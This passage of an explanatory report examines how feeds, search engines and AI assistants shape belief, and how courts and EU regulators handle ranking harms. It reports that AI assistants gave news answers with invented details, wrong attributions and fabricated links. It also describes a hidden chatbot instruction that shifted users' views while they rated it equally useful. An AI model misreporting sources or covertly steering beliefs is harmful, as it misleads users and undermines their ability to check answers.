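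Random assignment makes it fairly clear that asking people to search raised their belief in false stories, but it's less clear that unreliable results were the reason. People who saw such results were more likely to believe the story, but they had also chosen different queries and may have been more inclined to believe it anyway. People who saw only very reliable sites were about as likely to believe false stories as those who didn't search, which is disappointing for the advice to search.

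Other studies have found that searching helps. *Can “Googling” correct misbelief?* found that it reduced false beliefs on average. In *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube*, 104 people found misleading videos less credible after looking up their claims, and their average rating of the content fell from 2.2 to 1.9. These people had doubted the videos before searching. Well-known falsehoods may also be easier to check, because fact-checkers have had time to answer them. But Aslett and colleagues found that searching still increased belief after several months, so time alone doesn't explain why the studies disagree.

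### The words people type

A query can also reflect what the searcher already believes. Leung and Urminsky (2025), in *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating*, asked people what they believed about subjects such as caffeine and nuclear power, then what they would type into Google to learn more. People who thought caffeine was healthy were somewhat more likely to ask about its benefits. The tendency was weak, with correlations of 0.13 to 0.24 across six topics, and most queries favored neither side.

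Search results could change people's opinions considerably. When the researchers told some people to search for "nuclear energy is good" and others for "nuclear energy is bad", the two groups' opinions afterwards differed by 1.39 standard deviations. For crime rates, the difference was 0.29. In a laboratory in the Netherlands, 52% of students who had searched for caffeine's benefits chose a caffeinated drink to take home, compared with 36% of those who had searched for its risks. These experiments used Google's actual results and came from outside Epstein's team, so they independently support the idea that search results can change opinions, at least for a few minutes.

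But people don't usually type such one-sided queries. In a more realistic test, half the participants chose their own search terms and the rest had to search for "caffeine health benefits and risks". Opinions that had differed by one point before the search differed by about 0.64 points after people's own searches and 0.55 after the broad one. Letting people choose their own terms therefore preserved slightly more of their disagreement.

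Leung and Urminsky tried several remedies. Making a second search didn't help, though only 130 people took part in that test. Asking people to consider how the opposite query might have affected them narrowed the difference between the groups but didn't remove it. The researchers also built a search engine that secretly returned results for a broader query than the user had typed. This changed people's beliefs more, and they found the results just as useful and relevant.

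The researchers measured how far beliefs moved but not whether they became more accurate. A wider range of pages is useful when both sides have a reasonable case, as with caffeine, but it may include more false claims when only one side does. Leung told Biz New Orleans, in *Tulane Study Reveals Online Searches Reinforce Bias*, that the team still needs to find out when broader results would expose people to more inaccurate content.

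### When a language model writes the answer

A search engine that returns links leaves the user to compare them. A system that writes an answer typically retrieves pages, selects passages from a few of them, merges these into one text and states a conclusion. It selects pages as a ranking does, but also does some of the comparing for the user.

Suppose five outlets report the police's estimate that 2,000 people attended a demonstration, and three report the organisers' estimate of 10,000. A user who reads down a page of links will probably see both numbers. An AI-written answer might give both, or it might say that 2,000 people attended and link to one of the five outlets. That link would be genuine and the number would match the source, but the reader wouldn't know that anyone disputed it. She would have to search again to find the other estimate, and she would have no reason to do so based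 on the answer.

Merging sources into one answer also makes systems harder to audit. Robertson and colleagues could score a page of search results based on the outlets listed on it. But if one sentence in an answer combines three articles, an outlet score can't show how much came from each or whether the answer kept their qualifications. To find out, someone has to compare the answer with its sources.

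In *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study that the European Broadcasting Union ran with the BBC, journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries put questions about the news to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages. According to AIB's *AI assistants misrepresent news content, says major study*, 45% of the answers had at least one significant problem. Sources were missing, misleading or wrong in 31% of answers, and 20% had major accuracy problems, including invented details and outdated information.

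Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, more than double the rate of any other assistant, mainly because of poor sourcing. If each assistant supplied a quarter of the answers, the other three averaged about 35%. The overall rate of 45% is therefore a poor estimate of what a user of any one assistant should have expected.

The 31% for sourcing includes invented links, sources that readers can't easily check, and stories credited to the wrong organisation, according to a companion guide from the BBC/EBU project. A wrong credit can damage a broadcaster's reputation over something it never reported. It also undermines the usual defence of AI-written answers, that readers can follow the links and check for themselves.

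The broadcasters have an interest in the result, because the assistants use their journalism and compete for their audience. The study also doesn't compare the assistants with other ways of getting the same information, such as reading the first search result or asking a colleague to summarise the news. The BBC/EBU report found improvements since an earlier BBC study, but cautions against comparing the two sets of results directly. The study covers 2025 versions of the assistants, which companies update often, so the exact percentages have probably changed.

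### Fewer reasons to click

Publishers worry that readers who get an answer won't visit the sites it came from. *The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)*, another study in Epstein's series, tested this on a small scale. People who saw an answer box above the mock search results opened 3.35 pages on average, 21% fewer than the 4.25 opened by people who saw only links.

Pew Research Center examined the everyday browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. They clicked an ordinary result in 8% of visits when Google showed an AI summary, compared with 15% when it didn't. They clicked a link inside the summary in only 1% of the visits where one appeared. But Google shows summaries more often for some kinds of query than others, and people may click less after those queries anyway. Google criticised Pew's method and said that total clicks from search to websites had stayed fairly stable.

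The fall in search traffic that Chartbeat recorded is hard to reconcile with Google's account, unless the traffic moved to other kinds of site. If AI-written answers caused much of the fall, the companies that provide them are reducing the income of the publishers whose reporting the answers depend on.

### What people believe after reading an answer

The answer-box study also measured votes. The number of people choosing the favoured candidate rose by 44.1% with slanted links alone and by 48.7% with the box as well, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. With about 210 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a modest effect. A short answer box is also simpler than the paragraphs that current systems write.

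Leung and Urminsky tested longer answers by showing people ChatGPT's replies to the same one-sided queries they had used with Google, such as "nuclear energy is bad". The replies came from GPT-3.5, a now outdated model, and acknowledged the opposing view. People's opinions still moved towards the view in the query. On nuclear energy, gas prices and crime, people shown replies to opposite queries ended up about half a standard deviation apart. This difference was much smaller than after Google searches for nuclear energy but larger for crime, so the experiments don't show that written answers are generally more persuasive than lists of links.

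In their last experiment, 793 people asked a chatbot how age affects mental ability. The researchers had instructed one version to give the most relevant and accurate answer, and another to give a balanced view with several perspectives. Both answered the user's question in about 250 words. People who got the balanced version had a more positive view of ageing minds afterwards, averaging 3.98 on the researchers' scale compared with 3.40 for the other version. Like the weight on replies in a feed, the hidden instruction was an editorial choice that applied to everyone who used that version. Users rated the two versions equally useful and relevant, so a company that relied on such ratings would not have learned that the instruction affected what people believed.

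## Who is answerable in court when a ranking does harm?

Experiments on feeds and search engines have measured shifts in opinion, but the most serious accusation against a feed is that it contributed to mass killing. In August 2017, after an armed group from the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, attacked police posts, Myanmar's army drove more than 700,000 Rohingya into Bangladesh. Soldiers burned villages, raped women and killed civilians, and a United Nations fact-finding mission called 10,000 deaths a conservative estimate. For years before that, army officers, nationalist monks and ordinary users had posted hatred of the Rohingya on Facebook.

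In its 2018 report, the UN mission called for Myanmar's senior generals to be investigated for genocide. It described Facebook as a useful instrument for people spreading hate, in a country where for most users Facebook was the internet, and judged the company's response slow and ineffective. The mission didn't say how far Facebook posts had led to violence, but asked for an independent and thorough examination of that question. It also regretted that Facebook couldn't supply figures on hate speech for Myanmar alone. The report was more cautious than the mission's chairman, Marzuki Darusman, who had told reporters that March that social media had played a "determining role".

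Facebook commissioned its own assessment from the consultancy Business for Social Responsibility and published it in November 2018. The consultants concluded that people had used Facebook to spread hate and incite violence offline. Most of their advice concerned content rules, enforcement and work with local groups. Alex Warofka, a Facebook policy manager, accepted that the company hadn't been doing enough before 2018 to stop people using the platform to "foment division and incite offline violence". He did not admit that the ranking had promoted hatred.

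Amnesty International concluded in *The Social Atrocity* (2022) that Facebook's algorithms had proactively amplified anti-Rohingya content and that the company had substantially contributed to the abuses, so it owed the Rohingya a remedy. Some of its evidence came from the internal documents that Frances Haugen had copied. According to a 2016 presentation, 64% of joins to extremist groups were due to Facebook's own recommendations. A later document reported that over 70% of the views of one video by Wirathu, a monk notorious for anti-Muslim preaching, came from Facebook suggesting it to people who had been watching something else.

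These documents show that Facebook's recommendations could spread extremist material and that some staff knew it. They are weaker evidence about Myanmar in 2017, because the 2016 presentation dealt with political groups in Germany and the Wirathu figure covers one video. Facebook introduced the "meaningful social interactions" formula in January 2018, so it cannot explain the violence of 2017. Facebook already ranked by engagement before then, but nobody has published a measurement of how that ranking affected Burmese users' feeds.

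### Ranking, hosting and moderation

Facebook might have contributed to the harm in Myanmar in at least three ways, by hosting the posts, leaving many of them up, and ranking them. Reuters reported that in early 2015 only two people who reviewed posts for Facebook could speak Burmese. Myanmar's army also ran its own pages. The military-linked accounts and pages that Facebook removed in August 2018 had almost 12 million followers between them, and those followers could have seen the posts even in a chronological feed.

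Suppose a post calling for an attack reached 100,000 people, and a chronological feed would have shown it to 60,000. The ranking then accounts for 40,000 of the viewers. But deleting the post at once would have kept it from all 100,000, so weak moderation accounts for all of them. Because the two shares overlap, there is no single correct way to divide the blame into percentages. It also matters who the extra 40,000 were. If the attackers were soldiers under orders, they may have taken part even without Facebook.

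A court would need some estimate of the 60,000, and only Facebook is likely to have the data to make one. Rohingya refugees sued the company in California in December 2021 for at least $150 billion, but the suit has produced no finding on what the ranking contributed to the harm.

### The Ethiopian claims in Kenya

Plaintiffs in a Nairobi case make a similar accusation about the war in Ethiopia's Tigray region between 2020 and 2022. The case centres on the killing of Meareg Amare, a chemistry professor, which Gathimba (2026) describes in *Meta Returns to Kenya’s High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia*. In October 2021 a Facebook post identified him as Tigrayan and linked him to the Tigray People's Liberation Front, which was fighting the government. Commenters called him a snake, and some urged others to act quickly, complaining that the posts would only warn him. Three weeks after the first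 post, a group of men followed him home and shot him dead.

His son, Abrham Meareg, is one of three petitioners. The others are Fisseha Tekle, a legal adviser at Amnesty International who says false posts about him make it unsafe for him to return to Ethiopia, and the Katiba Institute, a Kenyan legal organisation. The petitioners allege that Meta's algorithms amplified hateful content. Meta replied that it isn't registered in Kenya and that its terms of service require such disputes to be heard in American courts, where it could have relied on American law's protection for online services.

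Kenya's High Court let the case proceed on April 3, 2025. It took jurisdiction because Sama, an outsourcing firm, had been reviewing content for Facebook in Nairobi when the petition was filed. The ruling therefore rests on content moderation, although the accusation is also about ranking. Mereja Media's *Meta returns to Kenya's High Court on Thursday* previewed a hearing set for November 12, 2026, on Meta's objections to new evidence. At that point, the court had not decided whether any of the allegations were true.

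The petitioners can more easily argue that Facebook failed to remove the posts about Meareg than that its ranking helped spread them. A post can go viral because users keep sharing it, so its reach alone doesn't show how much the algorithm contributed. In an opinion piece critical of Meta, Gathimba writes that Facebook preferred "soft actions" to removing inciting posts because removal might have lowered its meaningful social interactions score. If the petitioners could prove this, the objective Facebook chose for its ranking would also help explain its weak moderation.

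### Two defences in American law

In the United States, companies sued over a ranking usually raise two defences. One is the First Amendment, which prevents the state from punishing most speech and protects an editor's decisions about what to print. The other is Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided.

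Congress passed Section 230 in 1996, partly in response to a New York court ruling that held the online service Prodigy answerable for a user's defamatory post. The court reasoned that Prodigy acted like a publisher because it moderated its message boards. Under that ruling, a company would have been safer if it never removed anything.

Neither the First Amendment nor Section 230 clearly covers a ranking. If the order of a feed is the company's own speech, the First Amendment may protect it, but Section 230 covers only information from others. If the ranking is conduct, like the design of a car, the First Amendment protects it less, and Section 230 may not apply because the complaint isn't about anybody's post.

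The companies can consistently claim both protections by arguing that ranking is part of publishing other people's words, an activity that is expressive under the First Amendment and that Section 230 was written to cover. Similarly, the editor of an anthology expresses something by selecting poems that other people wrote. Even if a company lost both defences, the plaintiff would still have to prove that the company acted wrongly and caused the harm.

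### Rankings as opinions

Search companies easily won the early cases. Search King, an Oklahoma firm that sold advertising links on sites with high PageRank scores, sued Google after its displayed score fell from 8 to 4. Google treated this kind of link-selling as an attempt to manipulate its results. A federal court dismissed the claim in 2003. It held that a PageRank is an opinion about a site's significance, that nobody could prove it false, and that the First Amendment protects it.

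In *Zhang v. Baidu* (2014), eight New Yorkers who wrote and made videos supporting democracy in China accused the Chinese search engine Baidu of hiding their work from US users. The court assumed Baidu had done so for political reasons and still dismissed the case. It compared Baidu to a newspaper, which can decline to publish views it dislikes.

In both cases the plaintiffs complained that a company had deliberately ranked them lower or left them out. That is close to what a newspaper editor does, so the First Amendment argument was strong. Neither court had to decide what protection a ranking deserves when nobody at the company had formed an opinion of the item being ranked.

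### The Supreme Court and recommendations

Nohemi Gonzalez, an American student, died in the Islamic State attacks on Paris in November 2015. Her family sued Google under a federal anti-terrorism law, arguing that YouTube had recommended the group's videos. The Supreme Court agreed to decide whether Section 230 covers recommendations, but in May 2023 it returned *Gonzalez v. Google* to the lower court without deciding the question.

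The court could avoid the question because of a second case, *Twitter v. Taamneh*, in which the family of a man killed in an attack in Istanbul accused Twitter, Google and Facebook of assisting the Islamic State. The court ruled unanimously that the family hadn't shown the knowing and substantial help that the anti-terrorism law requires. The recommendation algorithms seemed to treat the group's videos like any others, matching them to users who were likely to watch. The Gonzalez family's claim was much the same, so it appeared to fail regardless of what Section 230 meant.

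*Taamneh* concerned a law against aiding terrorists, and under that law it helped the companies that their systems recommended content without regard to what it was. In a negligence case, a plaintiff might complain about exactly that disregard. The ruling therefore does not establish that recommending is harmless, though it is sometimes read that way.

The Supreme Court addressed feeds more directly in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024). Florida and Texas had passed laws restricting large platforms' power to remove or demote users' posts, and NetChoice, a trade association for technology companies, challenged them. The Court sent both cases back because the lower courts hadn't considered the full range of services the laws might affect. But Justice Elena Kagan's majority opinion explained that a platform makes expressive choices protected by the First Amendment when it applies its own content standards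 to a feed such as Facebook's.

In a footnote, the Court declined to address feeds whose algorithms respond "solely to how users act online", without regard to content standards. Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote separately that the First Amendment might apply differently to an algorithm that simply showed users whatever it predicted they would like.

It's hard to say which feeds the footnote describes. X's feed ranks posts by a user's predicted actions, which sounds like the excluded kind. But people at X chose which actions count, and the system also filters out some content. A judge could treat those choices and filters as content standards, or as a minor addition to a system that follows users' behaviour. Critics and defenders of the word "editor" disagree over the same question, and a court may have to answer it from source code.

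### Anderson and the rulings against it

In 2021 Nylah Anderson, a ten-year-old girl in Pennsylvania, died after attempting the "Blackout Challenge", in which people choke themselves until they pass out. TikTok had put a video of it in her feed. Her mother sued, and a trial judge dismissed the case under Section 230. In August 2024 the federal appeals court for the Third Circuit revived the case, without finding TikTok liable for her death. The court reasoned that if a curated feed is the platform's own expression under *Moody*, then TikTok's recommendation was its own speech, which Section 230 doesn't protect. It suggested that the answer might have been different if Nylah had found the video by searching.

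*Anderson v. TikTok* accepts the companies' claim that feeds are expressive and uses it to deny them protection under Section 230. But *Moody* interpreted the First Amendment, not Section 230, and the anthology example shows why it is doubtful that its reasoning carries over. A newspaper expresses itself by choosing which letters to print, but choosing other people's letters is also a clear case of publishing. Under the *Anderson* approach, Section 230 would give little protection to any service that selects content.

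Combined with the *Moody* footnote, the approach also means that a company that ranks by its own standards may gain First Amendment protection but lose Section 230 immunity, while the reverse may be true of one that leaves ranking entirely to users' behaviour.

Other appeals courts have disagreed with the Third Circuit. In *Force v. Facebook* (2019), a case brought by victims of Hamas attacks, the Second Circuit had already held that arranging and recommending others' content is part of publishing it. The Fourth Circuit took the same view in *M.P. v. Meta* in February 2025. The plaintiff was a daughter of Clementa Pinckney, the pastor whom a white supremacist murdered along with eight other people at a Charleston church in 2015. She argued that Facebook's algorithm was a defective product and had helped radicalise the killer. The court held that Section 230 barred her claim because arranging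 posts is a publisher's job even when an algorithm does it. It also found that she hadn't plausibly alleged that Facebook caused the murders.

In July 2025, a New York appeals court voted three to two to dismiss a similar claim over the racist murder of ten people at a Buffalo supermarket. The majority reasoned that Section 230 protected the companies if the feeds were others' content, and the First Amendment protected them if the feeds were the companies' own speech. The majority described the result as "Heads I Win, Tails You Lose". The dissenting judges would have let the families argue that the feeds were dangerous products.

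### Feeds as defective products

Lawyers for young users have tried to avoid both defences by suing over the platforms' features rather than the posts. California's state courts have more than 3,300 such cases against Meta, Google, Snap and TikTok, and Judge Carolyn Kuhl of the Los Angeles Superior Court has decided which claims may go to a jury.

The first plaintiff to reach trial was a young woman known as K.G.M., who said that using social media from a young age had contributed to her anxiety and depression. Meta argued that infinite scroll, which keeps loading new posts as a user scrolls, had merely led her to watch other people's content. Judge Kuhl rejected that argument in the Los Angeles Superior Court's *Ruling on Submitted Matter* (2025). She held that a feature that draws someone into compulsive viewing can itself be a cause of harm, even though there would have been nothing to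 view without the posts. She also thought that endless scrolling was unlike a publisher's choice of what to compile, so *Moody* didn't protect it.

The plaintiffs in *Anderson* and in the case before Kuhl both got past Section 230, but for nearly opposite reasons. The Third Circuit treated TikTok's selection of videos as speech in *Anderson*, while Kuhl allowed claims over features that aren't speech. Daily Journal's *Beyond the warning label* says the Third Circuit "reached the same conclusion," but an appeals court could accept either argument and reject the other.

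On March 25, 2026, after a seven-week trial and more than eight days of deliberation, the jury found against both remaining defendants, Meta and YouTube. Snap and TikTok had settled beforehand. The jury awarded $3 million in compensation and another $3 million as punishment, and assigned 70% of the responsibility to Meta.

None of the questions jurors answered in K.G.M. v. Meta Platforms mentions ranking, and the verdict form doesn't record which features they thought had hurt the plaintiff, although the verdict is often described as a judgment on the algorithm. The questions, in Los Angeles Superior Court's *Verdict Form — Meta* (2026), were whether Meta was negligent in the "design or operation" of Instagram, whether it should have known of a danger to minors and failed to warn of it, and whether this was a substantial factor in harming K.G.M. R Street Institute's *What K.G.M. v. Meta Platforms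 Means for Liability and Free Speech* lists recommendation systems among the features she had blamed, along with infinite scroll and autoplay. But Calvert (2026), in *Why the Feel-Good K.G.M. Social Media Verdict is Troubling*, reports that the judge told jurors they couldn't hold a company liable for "recommending any third-party content".

The jurors could have found that the design was a substantial factor in harming K.G.M. and still thought that the content she watched hurt her too. Calvert, who thinks the verdict was mistaken, describes a central finding that the content was not what harmed her, but the verdict form contains no such finding.

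Design features such as infinite scroll probably can't be separated so cleanly from recommendations. Infinite scroll removes the places where a user might stop, but nobody would scroll for hours unless the ranking supplied posts that made them want to go on. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, this pull to continue, called moreishness, causes the harm. A jury that must ignore recommendations is therefore judging only part of what keeps users scrolling. *Google and Meta denied new trial in social media addiction lawsuit* (The American Bazaar, 2026) reports that Kuhl nevertheless refused a new trial on June 9, finding substantial evidence that Instagram's design had harmed K.G.M. "regardless of any of the content found on that platform".

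Critics also object to the theory behind the suit. The legal scholar Erwin Chemerinsky, whom Calvert quotes, points out that novels and television series end on cliffhangers to keep their audience. The comparison fits autoplay better than personalised ranking, because a novelist can't adjust the next chapter to each reader's behaviour. The Wall Street Journal's editorial board noted that K.G.M. had been exposed to domestic abuse as a young child. Her history bears on how much of her distress the apps caused, but California's test doesn't require them to be the only cause. The verdict rests on evidence about one person, so it can't show how Instagram affects teenagers in general.

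### Verdicts, appeals and settlements

ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict* (2026) reported Meta's appeal in July, and YouTube appealed a few days later. The appeals are likely to test whether Section 230 covers recommendation algorithms, according to *K.G.M. v. Meta Platforms, Inc* on The Race to the Bottom, a corporate law blog. The test would be indirect, since the jury wasn't allowed to base liability on recommendations.

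The table shows the other main results of 2026, drawn largely from Cyprus Mail's *Social media giants face thousands of US lawsuits* (2026).

| Case | Result | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| New Mexico v. Meta, first suit | Jury and judge ordered more than $940 million; Meta is to appeal | Failure to protect minors from sexual exploitation |
| Kentucky school district | $27 million in settlements before a June trial | Costs of dealing with pupils' social media use |
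| Nearly every state v. Meta | Settlement in August for up to $18 billion | Harm to minors from design, including recommendations |
| New Mexico v. Meta, second suit | Judge ordered a $25 billion penalty in October; Meta is to appeal | Misleading users about privacy and the handling of hate speech |
| K.D.B. and S.J., two teenagers | Confidential settlements with all four companies by November 2 | Compulsive use and mental health |

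The largest penalty was for what Meta told users, and no verdict in the table was based on a finding that a ranking caused harm. K.G.M.'s case was still the only individual case with a verdict when Snap settled with K.D.B. and S.J. just before opening statements.

The states' case came closest to challenging the ranking itself. The states complained about how Meta's systems selected and promoted content to children, as well as about scrolling and notifications. But the settlement ended the trial without a verdict, and Meta admitted no wrongdoing, according to Anadolu Agency's *What will change for teens after Meta’s landmark settlement?*. Meta can keep the algorithms behind its main feeds, but teenagers in the participating states will get a two-hour daily limit across Facebook and Instagram and the option of a chronological feed, which parents can make the default.

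Settlements save the companies legal costs and the risk of larger penalties. They also keep executives off the witness stand and internal documents out of public view (The Straits Times, *Snap settles US social media trial days after Meta*, 2026). The states settled with Meta the day after Adam Mosseri, by then head of Instagram, testified, and before Mark Zuckerberg was due to testify. A company can pay a settlement without having to explain its ranking in court, which Google had to do in the antitrust case.

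### Laws on addictive feeds

New York and California have tried to regulate feeds without requiring proof that a feed harmed a particular child. New York's law, from June 2024, bars platforms from giving anyone under 18 an "addictive feed" without a parent's consent. California passed a similar law that September. Both define such a feed, roughly, as one that uses information about the viewer or her device to select or prioritise users' posts. Both laws broadly exempt feeds made up of accounts she has chosen to follow and the results of her searches.

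The definition of an addictive feed depends on personalisation and doesn't mention engagement. A feed that ranked posts by predicting which ones a girl would later say had been worth her time would count as addictive, but one that showed every child in the state the posts with the most angry comments might not. Legislators presumably chose personalisation because an inspector can check for it more easily than for a company's objective, but it's an imperfect measure of what worries parents.

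NetChoice challenged California's law as a violation of the First Amendment. In September 2025 the Ninth Circuit appeals court refused to block the law's rules on feeds as a whole. It held that whether a feed is expressive depends on how its algorithm works, and that NetChoice hadn't shown that enough of the affected feeds were. The court did block a rule requiring platforms to hide like counts from minors by default. Meta, Google and TikTok then filed their own suits, which let them argue about their particular feeds. The law set January 1, 2027, as the date when platforms must start working out which users are minors, instead of acting only when they know.

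New York's ban takes effect 180 days after the state's attorney general finalises the rules she proposed in September 2025. She can seek up to $5,000 per violation. A company would then be answerable for supplying the feed, whether or not the feed harmed the child. The state would not have to prove causation, which is the hardest part of cases like K.G.M.'s, so a ruling under these laws would not establish whether personalised ranking is harmful.

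### Nobody chose the item

Underneath these cases is a philosophical argument that may leave nobody to blame. The philosopher Andreas Matthias called it the "responsibility gap" in a 2004 paper on machines that learn. Applied to a feed, it runs as follows:

1. People are responsible for an outcome only if they could foresee and control it.
2. A ranking algorithm learns its detailed behaviour from data, after its engineers have finished their work.
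3. The engineers therefore couldn't foresee or control its decision to show a particular video to a particular child.
4. The algorithm isn't the kind of thing that can bear responsibility.
5. So nobody is responsible for that decision.

The premises are fairly plausible. Nobody at TikTok picked the Blackout Challenge for Nylah Anderson, and perhaps nobody there could have explained exactly why it appeared in her feed.

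Responsibility doesn't usually require anyone to foresee the particular event. A landlord who leaves a staircase broken is to blame when a tenant falls because he could foresee that somebody would, even if he couldn't predict who or when. Similarly, people at a company choose the objective and the weights, decide to release the system, and decide whether to keep it after complaints. They can foresee kinds of outcome even when they can't foresee single ones. The verdict form in K.G.M.'s case required jurors to consider this sort of knowledge. They had to decide whether Meta knew or should have known that the design was likely to be dangerous to minors, not whether anyone at the company had chosen a post for her.

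The reply is most convincing when the company had been warned. Activists in Myanmar told Facebook about incitement on the platform years before 2017. By 2020 Facebook's researchers had described what the new ranking rewarded, and Anna Stepanov had recorded Zuckerberg's condition that a fix must not reduce MSI too much. By then, a particular person knew of a problem and had the power to act.

It works less well when the harm is a surprise. Staff at the Chinese video platform promoted bedtime reminders to get people to sleep, but late-night use rose. It would be harsh to blame them for the first week, but they would have had no such excuse if they had run the same campaign again. Responsibility can also be hard to assign inside a large company, where one team sets the weights, another builds the model and a third approves the launch. Plaintiffs deal with this by suing the company, which doesn't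 establish which of its employees should have acted differently.

Choosing the objective also doesn't make a company responsible for everything that follows. Facebook's failures don't reduce the responsibility of Myanmar's generals for the killings they ordered. Anyone who also blames the ranking still has to show that it made a difference, and the lack of a figure for what a different feed would have shown is a bigger obstacle to that than the responsibility gap.

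## What can regulators and researchers make platforms disclose or change?

Regulators can act before anyone claims that a ranking hurt them, whereas courts usually examine a ranking only after such a claim. Regulators can require a company to describe its system, offer an alternative, study its own risks and give outside investigators access. They can fine a company that refuses, without having to prove that its feed harmed a particular person.

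The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA), which became law in 2022, combines all these powers. Its strictest duties apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. The European Commission, the EU's executive, supervises these companies and can fine them up to 6% of their worldwide annual turnover.

### Describing the ranking

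Article 27 of the agreed text published by the Council of the EU (2022) requires platforms to set out the "main parameters" of their recommender systems in plain language. Platforms must name the most significant criteria and give reasons for their relative importance. A platform that offers several rankings must let users switch between them where the ranked items appear.

The article requires reasons but not numbers, so a platform could comply by writing that it favours posts a user is likely to like or reply to, and that replies count for more because they take more effort. That statement would be true whether the weight on replies was 2 or 50. Even with the numbers, readers couldn't tell which posts a trained model predicts a particular user will reply to.

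Article 40 gives regulators access to more than the public gets, by requiring large platforms to explain the design, logic, functioning and testing of their recommender systems when asked. Test results may be the most useful information, because companies routinely compare versions of a feed on real users. In January 2025 the Commission asked X for internal documents about its recommender system and recent changes to it, and ordered the company to preserve documents about later changes.

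### Looking for risks

Article 34 requires the largest services to assess their "systemic risks" every year, and before launching anything likely to affect those risks critically. The risks include the spread of illegal content and any "actual or foreseeable" negative effects on fundamental rights, civic discourse, elections, minors and mental wellbeing. Companies must consider how the design of their recommender systems contributes to these risks. Article 35 requires them to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures to reduce these risks, which may include changing the ranking.

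Because foreseeable effects count, a company whose researchers warn that its formula rewards outrage can't wait for proof that users' attitudes have changed. But each company writes its own assessment. It could truthfully report that it found no effect on individual users in its experiments, yet miss any effect on what parties and publishers post.

The most specific official criticism of a feed so far is the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* (November 6, 2026). The Commission said that the more a user interacts with one type of content, the more of it TikTok recommends, which can harm people when the videos concern sadness, isolation or body image. Its preliminary view is that TikTok neither assessed this "rabbit hole effect" properly nor did enough about it.

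The Society for Computers & Law's *TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed under scrutiny* reports that the Commission found TikTok's algorithm gives more weight to viewing time than to users' explicit requests to see less of something. Pressing "not interested" may therefore do little for someone who still watches such videos to the end. The Commission suggested that TikTok rely more on explicit preferences, stop using viewing time as a signal, make the controls easier to find, and test the algorithm regularly. Cybernews' *EU finds TikTok’s recommendation algorithm in breach of DSA* reports that TikTok called the Commission's statements "fundamentally inaccurate" and said they distorted how its platform works.

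If the Commission is right, TikTok's feed gives more weight to what people do than to what they say they want. A regulator with inside access can establish that, but an Article 27 description might leave it out. The finding is still preliminary, and the published summary has no estimate of how many users enter such loops or how much worse they feel. If TikTok stopped using viewing time, the feed might come to depend on likes and comments, which have problems of their own, because most people probably press "not interested" rarely. Regular testing may be the most important of the Commission's suggestions, though it is the least dramatic.

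### Auditors paid by the platform

An "audit" under the DSA is closer to a financial audit than to an experiment with test accounts. Article 37 requires large services to pay an independent firm to check their compliance at least once a year, and they must give the firm access to all relevant data and premises. The firm can't have sold the company related non-audit services in the previous 12 months, audited it for more than ten years in a row, or accepted a fee that depends on the result.

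The auditor gives an opinion that is positive, positive with comments, or negative. Unless the opinion is fully positive, the company has a month to adopt the recommendations or justify not doing so. It must publish the audit report within three months of receiving it, but may remove confidential information from the public version.

These auditors can see internal experiments that no outsider could reconstruct. But their job is to judge whether the company complied with the law, and a positive opinion on Article 34 means only that the company assessed its risks diligently. Nobody has set a standard for how much a feed may amplify anger, for instance, so an auditor who measured the amplification would have nothing to compare it with.

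### The Dutch chronological feed case

Article 38 requires very large platforms to offer at least one version of each recommender system that doesn't use profiling. Profiling is the automated use of personal data to evaluate or predict a person's characteristics, such as their interests. According to a European Parliament summary, the duty also covers search engines. A chronological feed of followed accounts would qualify, but so would a single national list of the day's most commented posts.

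Meta offered chronological feeds on Facebook and Instagram. On Instagram the option was behind the logo at the top, and on Facebook it was in a separate menu, according to Neowin's *Meta must stop forcing algorithmic feeds on users, court rules*. The apps also didn't save the choice when users reopened them or moved to another section. Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights group, sued Meta shortly before the Netherlands' general election of October 29, 2025.

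On October 2, 2025, the Amsterdam District Court ordered Meta to keep a user's choice of feed in place (Golunova, *Dutch court orders Meta to ensure Dutch users’ right*, 2025). The court considered the automatic return to the profiled feed a prohibited "dark pattern", a design that works against users' choices (CADE, *Amsterdam court orders Meta to make no-profiling feeds easy to choose*). Meta appealed but made the change for Dutch users from January 1, 2026. Bits of Freedom (2026) says Meta withdrew all its substantive objections one working day before the appeal hearing. The appeal court upheld the order on March 10, and Meta said it would challenge it further (Reuters, *Dutch court upholds ruling forcing Meta to offer chronological feeds*, 2026).

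DSA Observatory's *Ineffective by design* (2026) treats the case as an example of private enforcement, in which an organisation relies on the DSA in a national court instead of waiting for the Commission to act. The case moved much faster than the Commission's own. It was also easier, because the judges didn't need to know how Meta's ranking worked or whether it harmed anyone. The order covers only the Netherlands, although Article 38 applies throughout the EU.

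A lasting choice of feed helps people who want it, but it may do little about political influence. In the experiment by Gauthier and colleagues, X users who moved to the chronological feed for seven weeks didn't detectably change their opinions. Publishers and political parties will also keep writing for the default feed as long as most people use it.

### Enforcement up to December 2026

The table lists the Commission's main actions concerning feeds, along with two that people sometimes mistake for rulings on ranking.

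| Company | Subject | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| X | Paid verification badges, advertising records and researchers' access to public data | €120 million fine, December 2025 |
| X | Risks from its recommender system, including the move to a Grok-based model | Investigation widened, January 2026 |
| TikTok | Addictive design, including personalised recommendations | Preliminary finding, February 2026 |
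| TikTok | Rabbit holes in the For You feed | Preliminary finding, November 2026 |
| Meta | Addictive design, including personalised recommendations | Preliminary finding, July 2026 |
| Meta | Visibility of political content | Under investigation since April 2024 |
| Meta | Reporting illegal posts and appealing against moderation | Binding commitments, November 2026 |

By early December 2026 the Commission had made 20 preliminary findings against all kinds of service but had fined only three companies, according to inSüdthüringen's *EU-Strafe droht*, a German news report. Temu and AliExpress are online shops, and X, the only social network, was fined for transparency failures. So the Commission had not fined any social media company for how its feed ranks posts.

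Critics call the Commission hesitant. It answers that its decisions have to hold up in court and that it wants better services rather than penalties for their own sake. That is reasonable, but delay is a particular problem with learned rankings because a platform can replace its ranking model while a case is still open, as X did. The Commission opened its TikTok case on February 19, 2024, and took more than two and a half years to reach its preliminary finding on rabbit holes.

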